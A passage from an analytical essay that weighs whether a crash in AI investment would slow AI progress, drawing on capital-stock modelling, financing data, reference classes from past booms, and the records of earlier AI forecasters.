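where *K* is its capital, *z* its productivity and α the share of income that goes to capital. The most profitable amount of capital is proportional to *z*. If productivity suddenly doubles, companies want twice as much equipment, whatever return their investors require. A surge in investment therefore shows how large a jump in productivity the companies believe in.

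The Wachters assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced old equipment, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. In the model, companies expand to the new level in the first year and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. The productivity multiple is then

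(2,452/620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 · 0.25) ≈ 2.7

More jumps of the same size may follow. The model gives each of the years 2029 and 2030 a 50 per cent chance of one, which leads to three scenarios:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Addition to output by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25 per cent | 5 per cent | 8 per cent | $441 billion |
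| Transformative | 1 | 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 19 per cent | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25 per cent | 58 per cent | 39 per cent | $3,192 billion |

After 2030, the chance of another jump falls to about 4 per cent a year. The Wachters get this number by assuming that the AI sector grows at the long-run dividend growth rate implied by the price of the whole S&P 500. That assumption is hard to accept when AI makes up only 8 per cent of output in the moderate scenario.

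The 50 per cent figure is also an assumption, which the Wachters chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. The scenarios' probabilities are therefore not forecasts based on evidence about AI research. The Wachters also acknowledge that investment reveals only what managers believe. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, as they were with fibre in the 1990s, or each company may be building for a share of the market that they can't all win. The method gives a multiple of 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle when applied to each company separately, so Oracle is betting on a much larger jump.

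A bust would hardly change the main estimate. If the five companies halved their spending in 2027 from its 2026 level, the formula would still give a multiple of about 2.0, because it assumes that money already spent was well spent. That assumption makes the model a poor test of whether there is a bubble.

It is more useful for showing that investment can fall sharply after a successful boom. In the moderate scenario, AI has become 2.7 times as productive, yet investment drops to $441 billion a year, about 60 per cent below the estimate for 2027. This is because companies need to build up to the new level only once, and then just replace old equipment. A deep cut in capital spending would therefore not show that the technology had failed.

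Under the model's assumptions, the five companies would own about $1.4 trillion of this equipment by the end of 2026. To cover depreciation of 25 per cent and investors' required return of 15 per cent, the equipment would need to bring in about $570 billion a year after running costs. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualised revenue of about $130 billion in the autumn, before any costs. The rest would have to come from other AI customers and from the companies' existing businesses, such as cloud computing and advertising, which use some of the same equipment.

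### From dearer money to slower progress

A bust would affect AI mainly by making money harder to raise. Ten-year US government bonds yielded more than 5.3 per cent at one point in October, and the economist Paul Krugman notes that the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default has soared. Government yields fell to 4.84 per cent on 5 November as shares dropped, but this helps AI companies little if lenders charge them a larger premium for risk. Selling shares also becomes a more expensive way to raise money when their price falls. A company worth $2 trillion has to give up about 4 per cent of its shares to raise $80 billion, and one worth $1.2 trillion has to give up nearly 7 per cent.

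Companies without large profits elsewhere would have to cut back first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) divides Nvidia's data-centre sales into $60.1 billion to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to smaller cloud providers, industrial companies and other businesses. Sales to the second group, which includes heavily indebted companies like CoreWeave, nearly tripled in a year, so a good part of the recent growth in chip sales may depend on continued lending.

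Existing contracts would delay the cuts. In March 2026 Microsoft had $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet started, some of which start as late as its 2031 financial year. By late October Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity from its suppliers, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and $203 billion of that falls due in its next financial year. These commitments don't oblige anyone to buy Nvidia's chips. If demand fell, Nvidia might have to sell them more cheaply, which would hurt its shareholders but help laboratories that still had money.

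Once companies started buying fewer chips, the effect on computing power would come quickly. Nvidia says its largest customers put its newest systems to work within about a month.

A rough calculation shows how much a cut might matter. Suppose that a quarter of installed equipment goes out of use each year, as the Wachters assume. Suppose also that computing per dollar keeps growing 1.5-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. If Epoch AI's index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and 2026 brings the recent average of 14 points, the results for 2027 are:

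| Spending by the five companies in 2027 | Growth in installed computing | Index points if algorithms improve as before | Index points if algorithms slow along with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,090 billion (the Wachters' estimate) | 2.3-fold | 13 | 12 |
| $755 billion (the same as 2026) | 1.8-fold | 11 | 8 |
| $378 billion (half of 2026) | 1.3-fold | 9 | 4 |

Halving the spending would reduce the expected progress by about a third if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, and by about two-thirds if their improvement slowed too. The actual reduction would probably be somewhere in between, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas but could use a smaller supply more carefully and drop their least promising experiments.

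The table counts all the spending as computing hardware, though part of it goes on buildings and power. It also holds research's share of the computing constant. A company short of money might prioritize paying customers, and research would then lose more computing than the table shows. The effect on released models would come later still, because models released early in 2027 will have been trained largely on equipment already in use in 2026.

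### Reasons for a smaller or larger effect

Chips already installed would lessen the effect of a cut in spending. The five companies would retire equipment faster than they replaced it, in dollar terms, only if their spending fell below about $360 billion, less than half the 2026 level. Even then, total computing power could keep growing, because new chips provide more of it per dollar.

The cost of reaching a given level of capability also falls rapidly. At the rates assumed in the table, the same result costs less than a quarter as much after a year, so a laboratory with half its former budget could still train a better model than last year's. Lower prices can bring in more customers too. OpenAI told investors that cutting prices for its cheaper models had increased their use.

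AI systems may do more of the research, as METR found at Anthropic. This would help a laboratory that could no longer afford to hire, but the systems run on the same chips as its experiments, so a shortage of computing power would slow both.

Governments could replace some of the lost money, but the sums are now very large. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion over a decade, and the five companies were on course to spend that much every 12 hours in 2026. A government could more easily fund a few laboratories than the whole industry. It might also hinder the industry instead, since AP reports that American voters in both parties are wary of AI and dislike the effect of data centres on their power bills.

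AI's need for capital is the main reason to expect a larger effect than in earlier busts. During the second AI winter, AI was a small part of the chip market. In 2026, data centres accounted for about 93 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. On 5 November, shares in three of the largest makers of chip-manufacturing equipment were more than 55 per cent below their June peaks, according to Cingari's *Chip Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020*. A long fall in AI orders would leave the chip industry with less money to develop its next generation of products. By Wright's law, lower production would also slow the fall in costs. Computing per dollar might then grow more slowly than the 1.5-fold a year assumed in the table.

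AI equipment also loses value quickly, whereas the fibre laid in the 1990s was still useful when demand caught up years later. If a quarter of the remaining equipment goes out of use each year, less than a third would be left after four years, though data-centre buildings and power connections last much longer. Cheap computing left over from a bust would therefore help researchers for only a few years.

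### Krugman on a recession

Krugman leaves open whether AI is a bubble, but he thinks that if an AI bubble burst, it would almost certainly cause a recession. He is very unsure how deep the recession would be but leans towards thinking it would be worse than the slump after the 1990s technology boom. Even if the recession were short, he expects the recovery to be very slow, with high unemployment for several years.

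Fund managers in the Bank of America survey named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets, but only 3 per cent of them predicted a recession. These views are compatible if the managers thought a burst was unlikely but would be very damaging. The S&P 500 was still above 7,350 after its fall on 5 November, so investors did not seem to be preparing for a burst.

AI spending is large enough to make Krugman's warning credible. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of American growth in the year to the end of 2025. Halving the five companies' 2026 spending would remove demand worth about 1.2 per cent of American output, although some of that loss would fall on other countries that make the chips or host the data centres.

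A recession could in turn reduce spending on AI. Some employers might buy more of it to save on wages, but others would cut their technology budgets. Alphabet and Meta could keep building if lenders lost confidence in AI, because they pay for much of their construction with advertising revenue, but that revenue usually falls in a recession.

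## The argument from past cycles to AI, premise by premise

People who expect AI to stall after a crash usually reason from earlier booms. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technologies that attract very large investments before they earn much have usually gone through a boom followed by a bust.
2. AI is a technology of that kind.
3. Busts of that kind have usually slowed technical progress.
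4. So AI will probably progress more slowly after its investment peak.

This is the strongest version of the argument. Because its premises are about what usually happens, a single counterexample can't refute it. It also assumes only that progress depends on money and that a bust takes the money away, not that the cycle is regular.

The first premise has fairly good support. About half of very steep rises in an industry's share prices ended in a crash, as did perhaps three in four booms that needed a large buildout. The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Internet traffic and the strength of chess programs kept rising through busts, while railroad building and research on machine translation slowed.

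Some of those examples don't bear directly on the conclusion. Miles of track and internet traffic measure how much people use a technology, whereas the argument is about what AI will be able to do. The few examples that measure performance, such as fibre capacity, chess ratings and transistor counts, are therefore the most relevant.

The "kind" of technology also has to stay the same throughout the argument. Anyone who takes the crash rate from railways and telecoms, because AI needs expensive infrastructure, and the slowdown from the AI winters, because they happened to AI, needs a reason to think that AI will share the worse half of each history. The railways had no equivalent of an AI winter, and the makers of expert systems did not build a continental network.

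### Which past cases resemble AI

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. To estimate the chance that a young driver will have an accident, an insurer could look at all drivers, drivers under 25, or drivers under 25 with the same model of car. Each class gives a different estimate. Drivers in the narrower classes resemble the young driver more closely, but there are fewer of them. AI also belongs to several classes, most of which contain very few cases.

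| Reference class | Examples | What happened to investors | What happened to the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure manias | Railways, telecoms | Heavy losses | The networks grew and became cheaper to use, though fibre itself improved more slowly |
| Earlier AI booms | Expert systems, Lisp machines | Funding and interest took many years to recover | The leading products faded while other methods improved |
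| General purpose technologies | Electric power, computing | Some busts, on no fixed schedule | Decades of improvement, with much of the economic gain arriving late |
| Accelerations of economic growth | Farming, industry | No useful precedent | Growth became much faster and stayed faster |

A forecaster who picks the first class should expect a painful crash followed by cheap computing. The second class suggests that today's leading method could lose its lead, perhaps to one that few people are funding now. Under the third, a crash in 2026 could still be followed by faster productivity growth in the 2030s. The fourth gives no reason to expect a slowdown.

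Each comparison has a weakness. Railways and fibre lasted for decades, but AI chips lose their value within a few years. Expert systems never had customers on the scale of Anthropic's. General purpose technologies are hard to recognise until they have spread, so the category includes only successes. The growth accelerations are the weakest basis for a forecast, because economic history contains only two and whether AI belongs with them is disputed.

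The best reference class for AI shares the features that cause the outcome being predicted. If that outcome is slower technical progress, the main feature is how much the progress depends on funding that might be withdrawn. AI in 2026 differs from AI in 1987 in this respect, because chip makers now depend on AI as well. The closest precedent may be fibre transmission, which improved much more slowly after the telecom crash, though lost funding was only one of several possible causes.

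### Whether research by AI makes this boom different

Unlike railways, AI systems might be able to do much of the research on their successors. If they can, progress might continue with less money and fewer staff. That would weaken the third premise but not the first, since a laboratory can automate its research and still go bankrupt.

The usual reply is that people said every boom was different. If promoters say this whether or not it is true, their saying it again about AI is no evidence either way. METR's findings at Anthropic have limits, but they are measurements and so can count as evidence.

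A better reply is that earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades. This did not lead to runaway growth, because other steps still needed people, materials or time. Whether AI follows the same pattern depends on how much of the research it can take over and how much the remaining steps slow progress.

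Estimates of the speed-up vary widely even for programming, which is the easiest part of research to measure. In METR's first randomised trial, which used tools from early 2025, experienced developers took longer when they could use AI. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, cites a later METR result of 1.04 to 1.2 times normal speed, which METR thinks is too low because enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 times in an April 2026 survey. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, estimates about 2 times. The gain for research as a whole is smaller.

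Specialists also disagree about what would follow if AI could do the whole job. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction, about hypothetical results. They ran the survey because some people expected automated research to transform the economy and others doubted it would. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's post, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's findings already make that prediction look doubtful, but both sides could claim to be right because "meaningfully" has no number attached.

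### A worked example

The next numbers are invented and serve only to show how the argument depends on its parts. Suppose the chance of a crash is 80 per cent. Progress slows in 30 per cent of the cases with a crash and in 10 per cent of those without one. The total chance of slower progress is then

0.8 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.26

or 26 per cent. If the 30 per cent is really 70 per cent, the total becomes

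0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.58

or 58 per cent. The crash rate has not changed, but slower progress has gone from unlikely to likely.

| Chance of slower progress after a crash | Total if a crash has a 50 per cent chance | Total if 80 per cent | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 20 per cent | 26 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 40 per cent | 58 per cent | 70 per cent |

In the top row, raising the chance of a crash from 50 to 100 per cent adds only 10 points. The difference between the rows is at least 20 points in every column. Yet researchers have estimated the crash rate from dozens of episodes, while nobody has a comparable estimate of how often technical progress slows after a crash. Someone thinking of telecoms might choose 30 per cent and someone thinking of expert systems 70 per cent, and there is too little historical evidence to tell which of them is wrong.

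By December 2026 the probability of a crash may not matter at all, depending on how a crash is defined. If it means a 40 per cent fall in share prices, chip makers have already had one, and the forecast depends entirely on what follows. If it means a deep cut in spending on data centres, none has happened yet. A forecaster who combines the probability of a fall in share prices with the consequences of a cut in spending will overestimate the danger.

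We also can't tell from the two numbers which event causes the other. Buyers gave up on expert systems partly because the systems disappointed them, so the technology's problems helped to cause the bust. Crashes and slowdowns could therefore occur together even if the lost money did nothing to slow progress. The correlation is still useful for forecasting, but the 70 per cent should be lower for a crash that began outside the technology. Investors in November 2026 worried mainly about borrowing costs and politics, which have little to do with whether models are still improving. OpenAI's reported revenue shortfall, which set off the December fall, is closer to disappointment with the product.

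### Predictions of a winter or a wall

In May 2018, Piekniewski argued in *AI winter is well on its way* that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had stopped scaling. AlexNet, the network that started the boom in 2012, had about 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Later networks used around 100 times as much computing but were not much better at recognising images. He thought more computing would help little without far more data, and that only simulated games could supply that much data. He also cited missed deadlines for self-driving cars, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car, and a drop in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's tweets from 0.67 a day in 2017 to 0.26.

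Piekniewski was right about the cars. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) lists the dates given at the time for self-driving cars: 2018 from Elon Musk, 2019 from General Motors and 2021 from Ford. Funding for self-driving companies slumped after 2021. But AI as a whole had no winter, and he was wrong about the data. The internet had enough text to train language models, which improved as they grew. He called a winter nearly certain but gave no date for it, so no outcome could strictly have refuted his prediction.

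Fournier-Viger reports in *Is the next artificial intelligence winter coming?* that a leading researcher at a 2018 conference thought a winter could begin within six months, because many companies saw no return on their AI projects, but no winter began in that time. A year or so later, *AI Winter Sets In* described the same fear but found little sign of a winter, even though DeepMind had cost its parent company Alphabet $570 million as of 2018.

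The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known claim that AI was hitting a technical wall in his 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He pointed out that models larger than GPT-3 had started to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and suggested that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". GPT-4 came out a year later, and the best models have improved greatly since. In early 2025, Marcus reviewed the essay and called it "bang on" in most respects, mentioning only OpenAI's research tool Deep Research as something he had not anticipated. He cited the models' continuing reasoning errors and made-up facts as evidence that he was right, but the models had improved despite those errors.

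The idea of a wall returned around the end of 2024. An interviewer for Communications of the ACM told Marcus that several people in the field now seemed to agree about diminishing returns from large language models. In Fortune (2025), Marcus wrote that he had always known scaling couldn't last forever. This has held up reasonably well as a claim about the size of training runs. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed, while very unsure, that no leading company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. But companies had also started improving their models by training them to reason step by step, and progress did not slow, so it would have been a mistake to predict a slowdown for the whole field from the trouble with one method.

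### Extrapolations of a trend

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted the future from exponential curves since 1990. He graded 108 of his predictions for 2009 and found 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. But *Assessing Kurzweil* compares several gradings and concludes that he can't claim more than 50 per cent accuracy. His predictions for 2019 did worse, and volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false. Kurzweil's admirers claimed 86 per cent accuracy for a Wikipedia list of his predictions, but Luu checked it and found 7 per cent correct. The results depend heavily on the list and the grader, but none of the outside results is close to Kurzweil's own.

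Luu traces many of the failures to the way Kurzweil used his curves. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would rise by more than a year every year within a decade. The actual increase was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide increase came from poorer countries catching up. For computer chips, his curve bent upwards because of a single data point from before silicon. Kurzweil extended the curve even though chip engineers already knew that performance would soon grow more slowly, because shrinking a transistor would no longer cut its power use in proportion.

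Extrapolation can also underestimate progress. The researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when computers would be powerful enough to train human-level AI. According to Scott Alexander's review of her forecast, quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. She had taken her rate mostly from one study of an easy task, on which researchers had little left to improve.

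AI 2027 is a harder test because it gave numbers and dates. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with a co-author, explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts actual progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, so a year of real time covered about eight months of the scenario's progress. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast $18 billion. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 per cent.

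The 65 per cent average rises to 75 per cent if every prediction gets equal weight, but almost half of the predictions concern computing power, where the scenario did well. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* regrades the scenario at 70 to 90 per cent, after dropping some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had gone badly. It also says the scenario was wrong about most of mid-2026, including its prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects. The forecasters graded themselves and may have been generous, though they published their misses and the spreadsheet behind the scores.

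Their dates for major milestones have been less steady than their short-term numbers. During 2025, they moved these dates later. By AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### What surveys of forecasters add

Surveys avoid some problems of both lists because the organisers choose the questions in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports forecasts from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected human-level machines soon.

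| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72 per cent | 88 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35 per cent | 62 per cent | 82 per cent |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24 per cent | 40 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
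| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.4 per cent | 2 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

The forecasts for test scores were good on the whole. Epoch AI suspects that the Cybench forecast was too low partly because respondents judged how hard the test looked instead of extending its trend. Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse, with some too high and others too low. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a good record over one year doesn't show whose long-term view is right.

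Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament were too cautious about AI. The tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions could be scored by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, September 2025) found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but that both underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. The superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

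A newer panel made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

These results may exaggerate the bias, because a record score can only go up. A forecast is proved too low as soon as a model beats it, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until its deadline. When forecasts are scored before their deadlines, only the underestimates can count as errors. The 2025 survey avoids this problem because all its questions had the same end date, and its benchmark forecasts included both overestimates and underestimates.

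### How selection affects both records

Readers are more likely to hear about bold predictions. Piekniewski (2018) reports in *AI winter*, a follow-up, that his first post drew nearly a quarter of a million views and coverage in Forbes and on the BBC. A post predicting another year of ordinary funding would not have drawn that attention. Undated warnings also have an unfair advantage, since anyone who keeps predicting a winter can claim success if one ever comes. The fair test is whether the winter came within the period the forecaster had in mind, but most forecasters never state that period.

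Extrapolators benefit from selection too. Kokotajlo became prominent largely because a 2021 blog post in which he predicted the next five years proved mostly accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right", then lists several exceptions. Many people made predictions in 2021, and the public later listened to one of the most successful. His record earns his new forecasts some extra trust, but less than if someone had picked him before the results were known.

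Failed forecasts of rapid AI progress are easy to find. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which it grades as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2025, and none did. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would obviously outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them, but Marcus noted in 2022 that not one radiologist had been replaced.

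Luu's comparison shows how hard it is to correct for this. All the futurists from an independent list did poorly. Luu then added, from memory, forecasters with better records, and admits that this may bias the comparison. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, got everything right, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. A perfect score on such questions is weak evidence of an ability to forecast AI, where extreme claims have sometimes been correct.

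Even so, forecasts that extended a measured quantity by a year or two have often been close, while warnings since 2018 that gave a date for a general slowdown have failed. Extrapolators did badly when they used a curve to make claims about society, or assumed that growth would speed up in fields where no one had measured it.

### The best case for each side

The trend's good record comes entirely from a boom. Since 2018, the industry has not had to develop models through a long shortage of money, so no one knows how well the trend would hold up in one. This is the best reason to take the cycles seriously. The trend partly reflects inputs that can't keep growing as fast as they have. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 300-fold in roughly three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in spring 2026. Two more periods like that would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times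 the output of the world economy. Spending on AI can't keep multiplying either. Past busts are a warning that such growth can end abruptly, before forecasters who rely on recent data see any sign of it.

Even the revised AI 2027 forecast accepts part of this. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the original pace, the scenario's final stage, from fully automated programming to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The revised forecast predicts that growth in computing power and staff will slow, and so moves the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This correction is based on those inputs and does not require a theory of cycles.

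However, the belief that something will stop AI's growth has been a poor guide to when it will stop. People who saw that one method was reaching its limits did not foresee the next, and readers who acted on their warnings would have underestimated AI for eight years. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls steady exponential growth a reasonable default for many measures of AI. Forecasters use a default when they lack better information. Neither this default nor Alexander's rule for how long trends last explains the trends.

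The example of Kurzweil's chips shows when to abandon the default. The engineers correctly identified a specific cause of slower growth and roughly when it would take effect. A shortage of money could be such a cause for AI, and the size of its effect would depend on how much companies cut their spending on computing and research. A fall in share prices makes those cuts more likely, but actual cuts would be a much stronger reason to change the forecast of AI's capabilities.
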